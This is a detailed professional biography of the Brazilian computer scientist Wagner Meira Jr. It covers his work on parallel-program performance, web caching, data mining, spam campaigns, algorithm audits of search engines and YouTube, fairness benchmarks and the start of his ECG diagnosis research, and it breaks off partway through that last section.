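# Wagner Meira Jr.: a professional biography of the Brazilian data mining researcher

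## Education in Brazil and the United States, and first research on the web (1990–2001)

Wagner Meira Jr. (born 1967) is a Brazilian computer scientist and a full professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), a public university in Belo Horizonte. He first studied the performance of parallel computers, then turned to the web and to data mining, the use of algorithms to find patterns in large collections of data. Most of his recent work concerns responsible AI, which means AI systems whose fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability people can check, and much of it deals with health.

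UFMG's computer science department, known by its Portuguese initials, DCC, teaches students from bachelor's to doctoral level. Meira has been a student or staff member there for nearly all of his adult life. Several of his main co-authors in the 1990s also taught there.

On his department page, Meira lists a BSc (1990) and an MSc (1993) from UFMG, followed by a second MSc (1995) and a PhD (1997) from the University of Rochester in New York State. He also lists a post as research associate at UFMG from 1993 to 2001, so he held it throughout his years in Rochester, which CNPq, Brazil's national research council, supported. He became an associate professor in 2002 and, according to UFMG, a full professor in 2012.

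### Waiting time and the Carnival tool

A program rarely runs eight times as fast on eight processors as on one, because the processors spend some of their time moving data, coordinating or sitting idle. The Rochester computer scientist Thomas LeBlanc and his student Mark Crovella called this time "lost cycles". Most programmers at the time dealt with it by measuring a program, changing something and measuring again. In *Parallel Performance Prediction Using Lost Cycles Analysis*, Crovella and LeBlanc (1994) argued that this was slow and a poor guide to how the program would run under other conditions. Mathematical models could predict performance, but few people used them. Meira joined this line of work early. Boston University's *Parallel Processing* page lists a 1995 technical report by Crovella, LeBlanc and Meira on a "Lost Cycles Toolkit".

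LeBlanc was probably also Meira's doctoral adviser, since he co-wrote all the main papers from the research. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Thomas LeBlanc* page lists five doctoral students, including Crovella but not Meira. The omission is weak evidence, though, because the project invites additions and corrections from its readers.

The research centred on a tool called Carnival, which Meira, LeBlanc and Alexandros Poulos presented in 1996 in *Waiting time analysis and performance visualization in Carnival*. Its main purpose was to explain why processors stand idle. This is difficult because the line of code at which a processor waits may be far from the code that makes it wait. An ordinary profile, which adds up the time a program spends in each part of its code, does not connect the two.

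A barrier is a point in a program that no process may pass until all of them have reached it. If processes A and B leave one barrier together, and A computes for 5 seconds before reaching the next while B computes for 8, A waits there for 3 seconds. A profile would attribute those 3 seconds to the barrier, even though nothing is wrong there. Meira, LeBlanc and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Performance of DSM Applications*, define the cause of such a wait as the difference between the two processors' execution paths since they last synchronised. An execution path is a record of the pieces of code a processor went through and the time it spent in each. The analysis removes whatever the two paths have in common.

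Suppose A spent 4 seconds updating its data and 1 second writing a log. B spent 4 seconds on the same update, 3 seconds obtaining locks (a lock lets only one process at a time change a piece of shared data) and 1 second fetching data from another machine. The update cancels, which leaves

3 s (locks) + 1 s (fetching) − 1 s (log) = 3 s.

More generally, if *t*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) and *t*<sub>B</sub>(*s*) are the times that A and B spend in a piece of code *s*, then A's wait is the sum of *t*<sub>B</sub>(*s*) − *t*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) over all the pieces, so pieces that take both equally long contribute nothing. Carnival displayed its explanations in much this form, with the operations of the longer path on the right, positive side of a window and those of the shorter path on the left. In the example, a programmer trying to shorten A's wait should start with the locks. The update takes up the largest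 share of the run, but speeding it up would not shorten the wait, because A and B would both reach the barrier sooner by the same amount.

To produce such an explanation, Carnival first inserted extra instructions into the program. As the program ran, these wrote a trace file recording the time and source code location of each important event. Three small tools then processed the trace in turn. The first found every wait and the pair of paths that led up to it. The second merged equivalent paths, so that a recurring wait did not have to be explained separately each time, and the third removed the steps that the paths in each pair shared. A graphical display then ranked the sources of waiting by their share of the total and linked each to its lines of code. NHSE's *Contents of this Asset file* (1997), an entry in a catalogue of software for parallel computing, lists Carnival as running on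 four different kinds of machine by April of that year, from a single Silicon Graphics multiprocessor to a network of Sun workstations.

### Tests on shared-memory clusters

The 1997 paper applied the method to distributed shared memory (DSM), software that makes the separate memories of several networked computers look to the programmer like a single one. DSM moves data between the machines automatically, which is convenient but leaves the programmer with little idea of how long a given line of code will take to run. The software handles memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. When one processor writes to a page, the copies held by other processors go out of date, and each of those processors must fetch the new contents over the network the next time it uses the page.

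For this setting Meira and his co-authors added a second technique, communication analysis. For each such request, it identifies the earlier write that put the page out of date, including the processor and line of code responsible. That write may itself have had to wait for the page because of an earlier write elsewhere, so the causes form chains. The analysis traces a chain back to the last time the same processor had to request the same page. It also sorts the requests into six patterns of use, based mainly on whether one or several processors write to the page and whether one or several read it. The two techniques complement each other because fetching a page delays the processor that fetches it, and then any others waiting for that processor.

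Meira and colleagues tested this on a cluster of DEC Alpha servers running TreadMarks, a DSM system from Rice University. Their first program, Water, simulates the forces among water molecules. Nearly half of its waiting occurred at the locks that guard individual molecules, because each lock operation was slow. About a quarter occurred at a barrier where the other processors waited for one to finish setting up the simulation, and the setup code also spent most of its time on locks. Slow lock operations on one processor therefore also delayed processors that were not using locks. Programmers had written Water for a machine with fast locks. The solution was to let each process add up its changes privately and apply them to the shared data afterwards.

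The second program, Ocean, models large-scale movements of the sea. A profile would have shown the delay at two barriers, but waiting time analysis traced most of it to communication in two loops elsewhere in the program. Communication analysis then showed that the loops suffered from false sharing, in which processors keep putting each other's pages of memory out of date while working on different data. Less than two percent of the loops' accesses touched data that another processor really shared, but the program had divided its grid into tiles that did not line up with the pages. Aligning the grid's layout to page boundaries cut the running time.

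Neither fix was new. A later release of Water already included the first, and Meira and his co-authors say that false sharing in Ocean should not be surprising. They could fairly claim that Carnival leads a programmer to the right lines of code, including in one case where a profile points to the wrong ones. The test was small, with two programs on four processors, and they did not compare programmers who used Carnival with those who didn't.

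In the same year Meira was one of nine authors of a paper at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), the leading conference in that field. *VM-Based Shared Memory on Low-Latency, Remote-Memory-Access Networks* deals with the systems underneath such programs, specifically shared memory built on networks that let one machine directly access another's memory. Meira's page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists Leonidas Kontothanassis first and Meira seventh, so Meira probably had a supporting role. Srinivasan Parthasarathy, listed sixth, wrote papers on data mining with Meira and Mohammed Zaki from 2002 onward.

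The last of the Carnival papers, *Using cause-effect analysis to understand the performance of distributed programs*, came out in 1998, a year after the doctorate. The analysis has to account for waits that spread from one process to another. If the example had a third process, C, waiting for a message that A sends after passing the barrier, that message would go out 3 seconds late. C would be waiting for A, but B's locks would be the cause, because A was itself held up by B. In a large program, such chains can run through many processes and soon become impractical to trace by hand.

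Böhme, Geimer and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying the root causes of wait states in large-scale parallel applications*, write that the 1996 and 1998 papers inspired their own method, which they describe as conceptually very similar. They built it into Scalasca, a set of tools for analysing programs on supercomputers. Scalasca's analysis is a parallel program that replays the recorded communication on as many processes as the original run used, whereas Carnival's analysis made only modest use of parallel processing. Böhme and colleagues applied their method to runs with up to 262,144 processes. They also added a way to measure how much time each delay wastes overall, so that a user can see which process and which part of the code waste the most. Their method separates the immediate causes of a wait from the distant ones, while Carnival took the spread of waits into account without making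 that distinction. Scalasca is still in use. Training slides from VI-HPS (2025), a virtual institute for supercomputing, date its latest release to April 2025 and list the tracing of delays as root causes among its functions.

### Web caches and electronic commerce with Virgílio Almeida

Meira and LeBlanc wrote the 1998 paper with Virgílio Almeida, a professor in Meira's department at UFMG who specialized in the performance of computer systems. The earliest papers that dblp lists for Meira and Almeida together are this one and three about the web, all from 1998. The two men were still publishing together in 2025, when they wrote about political talk on the chat platform Discord.

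Those three papers concern caches. A web cache, or proxy, is a server that keeps copies of the pages its users have fetched, so that the next person who wants a page gets it from nearby. Operators can stack caches in a hierarchy, in which a cache that lacks a page passes the request to the one above. Each extra level makes it more likely that a page will be found close to the user but adds delay when no cache has it, so one has to measure whether a hierarchy improves performance. Meira and Almeida, with Erik Fonseca and Cristina Murta, analysed the performance of such hierarchies in two of the papers. The third, on which Almeida is the first author, is about how geography and culture influence the requests that reach a proxy. This influence matters because a cache saves nothing unless different users request the same pages.

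Meira also continued to work in his earlier specialty. In 1999 he published a design for a scalable cache server, SHMSquid, with Goedson Paixão and Fernando Sanches. Squid is a widely used free cache program and SHM is a common abbreviation for shared memory, so the design probably drew on his Rochester work. He also published a paper that year on encoding video with several processors at once.

By then he and Almeida had also begun to study online trade. In 1999 they wrote two papers on electronic brokers, sites that connect buyers with sellers, together with Victor Ribeiro and Nivio Ziviani, a UFMG colleague known for his work on search engines. *A Quantitative Analysis of the User Behavior of a Large E-Broker* is about what visitors do on one such site, and *Efficiency Analysis of Brokers in the Electronic Marketplace* is about how well brokers do their job.

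The following year, Meira and Almeida wrote *In search of invariants for e-business workloads* (2000) with Daniel Menascé, a computer scientist at George Mason University in Virginia, and three others, for a conference on electronic commerce. A workload is the stream of requests that a system has to serve. On an ordinary website of the time, most requests were for a page or a picture, whereas a customer in an online shop searches, looks at products, fills a basket and perhaps pays, and these actions put very different loads on the servers. An invariant is a property of the workload that recurs across sites. Where such properties exist, an engineer can plan the capacity of a new shop from measurements taken at an old one.

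Much the same team followed this in 2001 with *Analyzing robot behavior in e-business sites*, on the automated programs that visit online shops. Robots take up server time as customers do but behave differently, so a site's operators need to tell the two apart when planning for customers. In 2003 the six researchers who wrote the 2000 paper returned to e-business workloads in a longer article in the journal *Performance Evaluation*.

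Meira also worked on the systems behind online stores. dblp lists papers from 2000 on a scheme for letting e-commerce sites grow and a tool for measuring the performance of complex ones, and a 2001 paper on where to place resources among distributed servers. Meira calls his laboratory at UFMG the e-Commerce, Systems Performance Evaluation and Experimental Development Lab, a name that covers his work in both halves of this period. In 2001, his last year as a research associate, he published with Ziviani and others on caching for search engines, and with Almeida and others on a tool for controlling one's privacy on the web.

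## Data mining at UFMG and the work with Mohammed Zaki (2000–2015)

Meira began to study data mining while he was measuring the servers of online shops. His first paper on the subject listed in dblp dates from 1999. He wrote it in Portuguese with Bruno Pôssas and two others, and it covers association rules that take quantities into account. A paper in English followed in 2000. Borgelt (2012), in *Frequent item set mining*, calls it "hardly an exaggeration" to say that research on association rules started data mining as a field.

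### Association rules

An association rule is a pattern of the form "records that contain X often also contain Y". For example, a shop might record five baskets: {bread, milk}, {bread, butter}, {bread, milk, butter}, {milk} and {bread, milk}. The support of the rule "bread → milk" is the share of all baskets that contain both items, which is 3/5. Its confidence is the share of baskets with bread that also contain milk, which is 3/4.

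Milk is in 4/5 of all baskets, so customers who buy bread are slightly less likely than average to buy milk, and the rule predicts worse than the base rate. Researchers therefore often add a third number, the lift, which is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain Y. A lift of 1 means that X makes no difference to Y. Here the lift is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94.

These numbers are easy to calculate for one rule, but there are many possible rules. A shop with *n* products has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets of products, which is more than a million for 20 products. Programs therefore first find the frequent itemsets, the sets whose support reaches a chosen minimum, and build rules only from those. They can skip much of the search because a set is never more frequent than any of its subsets. Butter is in 2/5 of the baskets, so if the minimum is 3/5, no set containing butter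 can qualify.

Meira and Pôssas also applied the idea to search engines. Between 2001 and 2005, they worked with Nivio Ziviani and Berthier Ribeiro-Neto on ranking documents using sets of words that occur together, rather than treating each word separately as older methods did.

### Databases that keep changing

Mohammed Zaki is a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. He received his doctorate from Rochester in 1998, a year after Meira, so they were almost certainly there at the same time. But their first two joint papers came out only in 2002, the year Meira became an associate professor. Adriano Veloso of UFMG, who had published with Meira on the same problem in 2001, was the first author of both. Srinivasan Parthasarathy, Meira's co-author on the 1997 shared-memory paper, also worked on both and may have been the link between Meira and Zaki.

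The problem was that a shop's database grows every day, and counting everything again after each change is slow. Veloso, Meira and colleagues, in *Parallel, Incremental and Interactive Mining for Frequent Itemsets in Evolving Databases*, describe two algorithms for it. The first, ZIGZAG, keeps the counts from the previous run. If an itemset was frequent before, then

new count = old count + count in the added records − count in the removed records.

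Suppose the shop deletes one {bread, milk} basket and adds {butter, milk} and {bread, butter}. The new count for {bread, milk} is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 out of six baskets, and the program has read only the three changed baskets to get it. If the minimum support is one half, {bread, milk} is no longer frequent, but {bread, butter} now is. ZIGZAG has no stored count for {bread, butter}, so it must scan the whole database to count it. The method therefore saves the most work when few itemsets are newly frequent.

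The second algorithm, WAVE, skips some of the counting. If an itemset's support hardly changes, or has followed a straight line closely enough, WAVE estimates the current value. It counts again only when it cannot make a good estimate, and the user decides how much error to accept.

Veloso and his co-authors tested the algorithms on 62 days of visits to the official website of the 1998 football World Cup, with 2,128,932 transactions and 4,768 different items. Nearly all the frequent itemsets stayed frequent from one update to the next. Once the database had grown large enough, ZIGZAG's running time stayed almost constant, and it was more than ten times as fast as ECLAT, an earlier algorithm of Zaki's. ECLAT starts from scratch each time, so the comparison measures the value of keeping old counts but doesn't show whether ZIGZAG is faster than other methods that keep them.

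The group also split the counting among several processors that share memory, which was close to Meira's work at Rochester. In *Efficient Data Mining for Frequent Itemsets in Dynamic and Distributed Databases*, Veloso and Meira dealt with the harder case in which the data are also spread across different locations.

### Anthill and Anteater

For larger jobs, Meira worked with two systems researchers at UFMG, Renato Ferreira and Dorgival Guedes. In 2005 they and six others presented Anthill, software that runs data mining programs on many machines at once. A programmer divides the work into stages called filters, which pass data to one another along streams. Anthill can run many copies of a filter on different machines, and a label on each message determines which copy receives it.

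The labels let the machines combine their results. To find frequent itemsets, each copy of one filter can count the sets in its own share of the baskets, so no machine needs to hold the whole database. It then sends each count on with the itemset as the label, so all the counts for {bread, milk} reach the same copy of the next filter, which adds them up.

Anteater, which followed in 2006 with Guedes as first author, offered data mining as a service over the web, so people could use parallel machines without programming them. The group continued this line of work in 2007 with a publication on how Anthill-style programs can survive failures, and in 2011 Meira and others used Anthill for a different kind of database query.

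### Lazy associative classification

A classifier learns from examples whose class is known, then assigns each new record to one of several classes. A decision tree does this with a series of questions, and an associative classifier with association rules that have a class on the right-hand side. The usual, "eager" associative classifier finds all its rules in advance. Many of them are never used, and it can miss rules that matter only for unusual cases.

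In 2006, Veloso, Meira and Zaki proposed in *Lazy Associative Classification* to wait until there is a case to classify and then look only for rules that apply to it. Their example records the weather on ten days and whether someone played outside on each. The day to classify is overcast, hot and windy, with low humidity, and a rule must hold in at least 40 percent of the records.

With ten records, a rule must hold at least four times. No rule about overcast, hot or windy days does, so the eager classifier has no rule to apply to the new day. The lazy classifier first discards the days that have nothing in common with the new one, which leaves five, and ignores every feature that the new day lacks. A rule now has to hold only twice. "Overcast, so play" and "hot, so play" both do, without exception. "Windy, so no play" also holds twice, but it fails on the third windy day and so ranks lower.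 The lazy classifier correctly predicts "play".

Part of the advantage comes from using a percentage as the threshold. An eager classifier with a lower threshold would find the same rules, but also a great many useless ones.

Veloso and his co-authors ranked the rules by information gain, a measure of how much a rule reduces the uncertainty about the class, and used only the best one. They tried the method on 26 standard datasets, with these average error rates:

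| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| C4.5, a widely used decision tree program | 17.1% |
| Eager associative classifier | 15.5% |
| CMAR, an earlier associative classifier | 14.8% |
| Lazy associative classifier | 14.0% |

The lazy version made about 10 percent fewer errors than the eager one and 18 percent fewer than C4.5. Its margin over CMAR, which combines several rules for each prediction, was smaller, and CMAR did better on six of the datasets. On labor, a dataset of job contracts, CMAR's error rate was 10.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the lazy version.

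To save time when searching for rules for each new case, Veloso and his co-authors used a cache, a technique Meira knew well from his work on the web. Different cases often need the same rules, so the program stored up to 10,000 of them and dropped the least used when it ran out of room. On a PC of the time, a full test took 6.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 for the eager version and 12.6 for C4.5.

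The three researchers also gave proofs that lazy rules are no worse than eager ones. These proofs are weaker than they sound because they assume that the rule with the highest information gain on the known examples will also predict best on new ones. On one dataset, ionosphere, the lazy classifier did slightly worse than the eager one, and the researchers suspected that it had fitted the examples too closely.

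Most of the follow-up work adapted the method to particular tasks. In 2006 Veloso and Meira applied it to spam and, with Zaki and others, to documents, where the rules could combine words, links and citations. *Multi-label Lazy Associative Classification* (2007), by Veloso, Meira and colleagues, extended it to records that belong to several classes at once. *Calibrated lazy associative classification* (2010), by Veloso, Meira, Zaki and colleagues, aimed to produce reliable probabilities, so that predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Veloso wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject under Meira's supervision in 2009, and the two published a short book about it in 2011.

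### Spam campaigns

Meira had worked on spam since at least 2004, when he, Virgílio Almeida and others published a study of spam traffic. For a larger study in 2008, Meira, Guedes, Calais and Pires from UFMG worked with Cristine Hoepers and Klaus Steding-Jessen of Brazil's computer emergency response team. *A Campaign-based Characterization of Spamming Strategies* used spam collected by honeypots, computers set up to look badly protected so that attackers will use them. Spammers hide where their mail comes from by sending it through other people's machines, such as open proxies, which pass on any kind of connection, and open relays, which pass on mail. The honeypots imitated both. They kept the spam and delivered only the test messages that spammers sent to check that the machines worked.

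The researchers analysed 97.5 million messages that two honeypots on Brazilian broadband networks had collected between July 2006 and June 2007. They first grouped the messages into campaigns, because counting messages individually would have given the biggest senders too much weight. Grouping them is difficult because spammers deliberately vary their messages, for example by adding random characters to a web address.

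Their program arranged the messages in a tree. It described each message by its language, type, layout and the pieces of its web addresses, and placed the most common features nearest the root. Messages from one campaign followed the same path down the tree until they reached the random part, where the path suddenly split into many branches. The program treated everything below such a point as one campaign, so nobody had to specify in advance where the random text would be. The method found 16,115 campaigns.

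Proxies carried 97 percent of the messages. Mail sent through HTTP proxies, the most heavily used kind, came from only 14 countries, while the small share sent through open relays came from 142. About 90 percent of the campaigns used only proxies, and the rest used both proxies and open relays.

Calais and his colleagues then looked for association rules. The most common pattern was that messages in Chinese sent through HTTP proxies came from Taiwan, with a support of 23.8 percent and a confidence of 86 percent. Its lift was only 1.1 because nearly four fifths of all the records came from Taiwan, so the rule is not much more informative than the one about bread and milk. A rarer but more informative rule was that sending machines running Linux used an open relay in 97 percent of cases, with a lift of 8.

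The researchers concluded that spammers probably used proxies directly from their own machines, since the language of the mail tended to match the country it came from. Mail sent through relays was often in Chinese and addressed to Taiwan even when it came from Argentina or Portugal, which suggested that spammers were sending it from infected computers they controlled. This is a reasonable reading, but the honeypot data did not show who controlled a machine. The researchers also had no independent list of campaigns to check theirs against, and they left the comparison with other grouping methods for later.

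Calais Guerra wrote up the work on spam campaigns in a master's dissertation advised by Meira, *Identificação e Caracterização de Campanhas de Spam a partir de Honeypots* (2009). The collaboration then studied how campaigns develop over time. *Caracterização Temporal de Estratégias de Disseminação de Spam*, by Totti, Moreira and colleagues, used 1.1 billion messages for this analysis.

### The research group

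Meira's laboratory at UFMG kept its name, which refers to electronic commerce and performance, but by this time much of his work was in data mining. In 2009 he formed a research group for it, *Sistemas de Inteligência e Descoberta do Conhecimento* (roughly, "intelligence systems and knowledge discovery"). CNPq's national directory lists him as the group's leader. According to its entry there, at the end of 2014 the group had five researchers, including Veloso, by then a colleague, and 25 students and trainees, from undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. The largest of its five lines of research was mining complex patterns, and the others were machine learning, computational intelligence, bioinformatics and visualisation.

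Meira became a full professor in 2012, while leading the group. CNPq's directory has marked the group's entry as removed since March 2017, but Meira continued to publish with several of the members.

### Communities and what their members share

Arlei Silva, a former student of the group, worked with Meira and Zaki on patterns in networks. Many networks include information about their members, such as the music that people on a social site listen to. In *Mining Attribute-structure Correlated Patterns in Large Attributed Graphs*, Silva, Meira and Zaki (2012) asked which of these attributes go together with close-knit communities.

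They define a community as a group of at least a chosen size in which every member has links to at least a chosen share of the others. For a set of attributes *S*, they take only the people who have all of them and the links among those people. The structural correlation of *S* is then

ε(*S*) = (people in at least one community) / (all people with *S*).

If 11 people like a band and 9 of them belong to such communities, ε is 9/11, or 0.82. Finding every community in a large network can take too long to be practical, but calculating ε only requires knowing whether each person belongs to at least one. The program can therefore skip any candidate group whose members it has all already found to be in a community.

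A high ε may mean little, as with bread and milk, because any large enough group of people will contain some communities by chance. Silva and his co-authors therefore divided ε by an upper limit on the value expected for a random group of the same size.

They tested this on 108,030 computer scientists from dblp, using words from their paper titles as attributes and joint papers as links. The words "base" and "system" were a very common pair, but only 4 percent of the 5,492 authors who used both were in a community of ten or more. For "grid" and "applic" (the program cut words down to their stems), it was 26 percent of 840 authors. The pair "search" and "rank" came first after the correction, at 635,349 times the limit. That number is so large mainly because 420 authors picked at random would almost never contain a community of that size, so it does not measure how closely search researchers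 work together.

Music gave a different result. On the site Last.fm, Radiohead had the most listeners in the sample and the highest uncorrected value, 0.11. After the correction, the combination of Sufjan Stevens and Wilco came first, with a score of only 1.14. Fans of famous bands form communities largely because those bands have so many fans. The measure also doesn't show whether friends pick up each other's tastes or people with the same tastes become friends.

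### The textbook

By the time of the network study, Meira and Zaki had been writing together for ten years. Their textbook, *Data Mining and Analysis* (Zaki and Meira, 2014), came out in May 2014. It has four parts: exploring data, finding patterns (including frequent itemsets and association rules), clustering (sorting records into groups without known classes) and classification. The book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students and introduces the mathematics as needed. Its chapters are short so that teachers can choose among them, and Zaki and Meira tried out the examples and exercises in class. The book's website has slides, videos and ideas for student projects.

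Cambridge University Press also published the second edition, in 2020. In *Data Mining and Machine Learning*, Zaki and Meira (2020) added a part on regression (predicting a number instead of a class) and deep learning, which had become much more important since the first edition. Anyone can read all the chapters online for free for personal use. It is hard to establish how many courses use the book, but the Texas A&M University library keeps it in its media and reserves section, where university libraries commonly put books for current courses. Zaki and Meira also continued their research together, and in 2019 they published a benchmark for fairness in machine learning with Almeida and Rodrigo Cardoso.

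## Studies of online platforms, fairness and medical diagnosis (2016–2025)

Until the mid-2010s, Meira mostly used algorithms to find patterns in what people did, such as what they bought or whom they wrote papers with. From 2016 he also published algorithm audits, which test how an automated system treats people or content. Auditors usually cannot see the system's code, so they compare its inputs with its outputs.

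### Beauty in image search

In *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness* (2016), Araújo, Meira and Almeida searched Google and Bing for photos of a "beautiful woman" and an "ugly woman" in the languages of up to 42 countries. They took the first 50 results of each search and kept the photos with a single face. A commercial program, Face++, then estimated each woman's race and age. The researchers counted it as a negative stereotype if black women made up a larger share of the "ugly" results than of the "beautiful" ones.

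On Google, black women made up 2 percent of the "beautiful" results in the average country and 19 percent of the "ugly" ones. Araújo and her co-authors reported a negative stereotype of black women in 36 of the 42 countries on Google and 13 of 17 on Bing. These counts are too high because the researchers accepted any z-score beyond 0.83, while the 5 percent significance level they said they were using normally requires at least 1.645 in a one-sided test. With the usual cutoff, their figures give 29 countries on Google and 9 on Bing. They also wrote that most countries showed a negative stereotype of Asian women, but their results showed one in only about a quarter.

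*Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016), which studied similar searches, found that countries with the same language get very similar images, so the results from Argentina, Mexico and Spain are hardly independent. Still, the average difference is large, and it also appeared in South Africa, where most people are black. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the supply of photos on the web or the way the search engines ranked them.

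In 2017 Meira gave a talk on fairness, accountability and transparency at WebMedia, a Brazilian conference on multimedia and the web. In 2020 he and his colleagues published their audit of YouTube at FAT*, a conference named after the same three topics.

### The YouTube audit

Journalists and non-profit groups had suggested that YouTube draws viewers step by step towards the far right. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of this on a large scale. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, the first author, did most of his work on the paper at UFMG. Almeida and Meira were co-authors, and had also worked with him on a 2018 study of hateful users on Twitter.

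The researchers divided political channels into three groups:

- The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views.
- The "Alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but often flirts with white supremacist ideas.
- The "Alt-right" openly supports such ideas, for example an all-white state.

To find the channels, the researchers started with well-known examples, searched YouTube for related names and phrases, and then twice followed the links from each channel to others. Two of them labelled the channels after watching at least five minutes of each. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest by discussion. Because the boundaries between the groups are blurred, they kept the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels. This left 85 Intellectual Dark Web, 112 Alt-lite and 84 Alt-right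 channels, to which they added 68 channels of ordinary media for comparison. Together the 349 channels had 330,925 videos with about 72 million comments from nearly 6 million users.

YouTube does not publish what people watch, so the researchers used comments as a substitute. By 2018, about half of those who commented on Alt-right channels also commented on the milder ones. New users might have started commenting on all three groups of channels at once, so this overlap alone does not show that anyone moved from milder channels to Alt-right ones. To look for such movement, the researchers picked out people who had so far commented only on milder channels and checked where they commented in later years.

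In 2017, for example, 1,251,674 people commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos. Of those the researchers could still trace in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video that year. The share was about 5 percent among people who had commented only on the ordinary media channels. The researchers could trace roughly 40 percent of the Alt-right's commenters in 2018 back to people who had once commented only on the two milder groups, and at most 6 percent back to the media channels.

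Most of this movement came from the Alt-lite. Of the people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web videos, about 6 percent later commented on Alt-right videos, hardly more than among people who had commented only on ordinary media. One comment was enough to count, and about two thirds of the 12 percent left only one or two. A comment doesn't necessarily mean agreement, but of 900 random comments the researchers read from the three groups, only five criticised the video. The researchers tracked only movement toward the Alt-right, so the study doesn't show how many people left it.

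### What the recommendation test could show

The second half of the audit covered YouTube's recommendations. Between May and July 2019, the researchers repeatedly collected the channels that YouTube recommended on each channel's page and the videos it recommended next to each video. They then simulated a viewer who starts at a channel and follows five recommendations, favoring those that YouTube showed more often. They ran this simulation 10,000 times from each group of channels.

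In the simulation, a viewer who followed channel recommendations from the Alt-lite came across an Alt-right channel in about 4 percent of walks. From the Intellectual Dark Web, the chance was 1.5 percent for the Alt-right and about 25 percent for the Alt-lite. Video recommendations almost never led to the Alt-right, and walks that started in the Alt-lite reached it about once in 2,000. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored videos from channels outside the collection, which made up more than three quarters of the recommended videos.

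The test showed that a path to extreme channels existed in mid-2019, mainly through a less prominent kind of recommendation, but not how many people took it. The researchers collected the recommendations without logging in, so they did not see what YouTube suggested to someone with a history of watching such videos. Most of the movement they had traced took place before 2019, when the recommendations may have been different. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged these problems and said they could not make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

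Later work disputed that role. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), a study of how people come to watch radical news on the site, found that most viewers of far-right videos arrived from a search, the home page or another website, rather than by following a chain of recommendations. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm leads people through a series of increasingly extreme videos. It is weaker evidence on whether YouTube promotes such videos at all, since the company also decides what appears on the home page and how search results are ranked.

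*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) partly answers the critics. It reports that two earlier audits, which used accounts with no watch history, found that about 5 and 16 percent of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. It argues that these figures are probably too low, because a real user's viewing changes what YouTube recommends next. Studies of real users, however, cannot separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own interests. The paper proposes using automated accounts that first watch a chosen set of videos, so that YouTube personalises its recommendations without human preferences affecting the result.

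Ribeiro and his co-authors had already argued that their evidence of movement between the groups holds whatever part the algorithm played. They are right, but for the same reason the evidence can't settle the dispute. People may have found the Alt-right through recommendations, through links elsewhere or through the creators themselves, who often appeared in each other's videos.

### A benchmark for fairness

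Besides auditing systems already in use for unfair results, researchers try to prevent such results when a classifier learns from biased records. By 2019 there were many competing methods for doing this, and Cardoso, Meira and colleagues (2019) built a way to compare them in *A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning*. Their framework lets a researcher raise the bias in a realistic dataset step by step and see when a method stops working.

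The main measure of discrimination is the gap between two groups:

gap = share of the favoured group with a good outcome − share of the disadvantaged group with one.

To vary it, Cardoso and his co-authors first fitted a Bayesian network to real records. This is a model of which attributes depend on which others, and with what probabilities. They then lowered the disadvantaged group's chance of a good outcome by a factor they called β:

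new probability = old probability × (1 − β).

If 37 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other have good credit, the gap is 17 points. Setting β to 0.5 halves the second group's rate to 10 percent and widens the gap to 27 points. The altered network can then produce as many artificial records as needed that otherwise resemble the real ones. The researchers use each method to train a classifier on these records, then test it on the original data.

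One of their datasets came from a US census, and the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. This table gives the gap between men and women in the predictions, with the accuracy in brackets:

| Method | No added bias | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sex | 16 points (85%) | 58 points (73%) | 60 points (72%) |
| Reweighting | 11 points (84%) | 26 points (80%) | 47 points (69%) |
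| Massaging | 5 points (83%) | 10 points (78%) | 0 points (68%) |
| Strong repair | 4 points (81%) | 3 points (80%) | 58 points (73%) |

Leaving out sex does not work because other attributes, such as being a wife, indicate it. Reweighting gives more importance to women with high incomes and men with low ones, while massaging changes the recorded outcome for some people. Repair alters the other attributes so that they reveal less about a person's group. Repair looks like the best of the four methods at moderate bias but fails completely at maximum bias, which a test on the original data alone would not have shown.

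The accuracy figures can mislead because the original records already had a gap of 19 points. A classifier that treats men and women alike will disagree with some of those records and appear less accurate. The benchmark also worked less well on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. The added bias hardly changed the classifier's decisions there, so the researchers learned little about how the methods perform as bias increases.

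Cardoso and colleagues also checked whether a classifier wrongly gives or wrongly denies good outcomes to one group more often than the other. A method could do well on one measure and badly on another. On the census data without added bias, massaging nearly closed the gap between predictions for men and women, but it wrongly denied men a high-income prediction far more often than women. The researchers concluded that users must decide which kind of unfairness matters most before choosing a method.

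### Reading electrocardiograms

Meira's medical research grew out of work with Antonio Luiz Ribeiro of UFMG's telehealth centre. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 views, called "leads". Many clinics in Minas Gerais, the state around Belo Horizonte, have no cardiologist, so they send their ECGs to a public telehealth network, where a cardiologist reads them and returns a report.

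The network's archive gave the researchers far more examples than earlier studies had. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) used 2,322,513 ECGs from 1,676,384 patients. Antonio Luiz Ribeiro led the project, Antônio H. Ribeiro was the first author, and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who also worked on the YouTube audit, was the second. According to the paper's contribution statement, Meira helped interpret the data.

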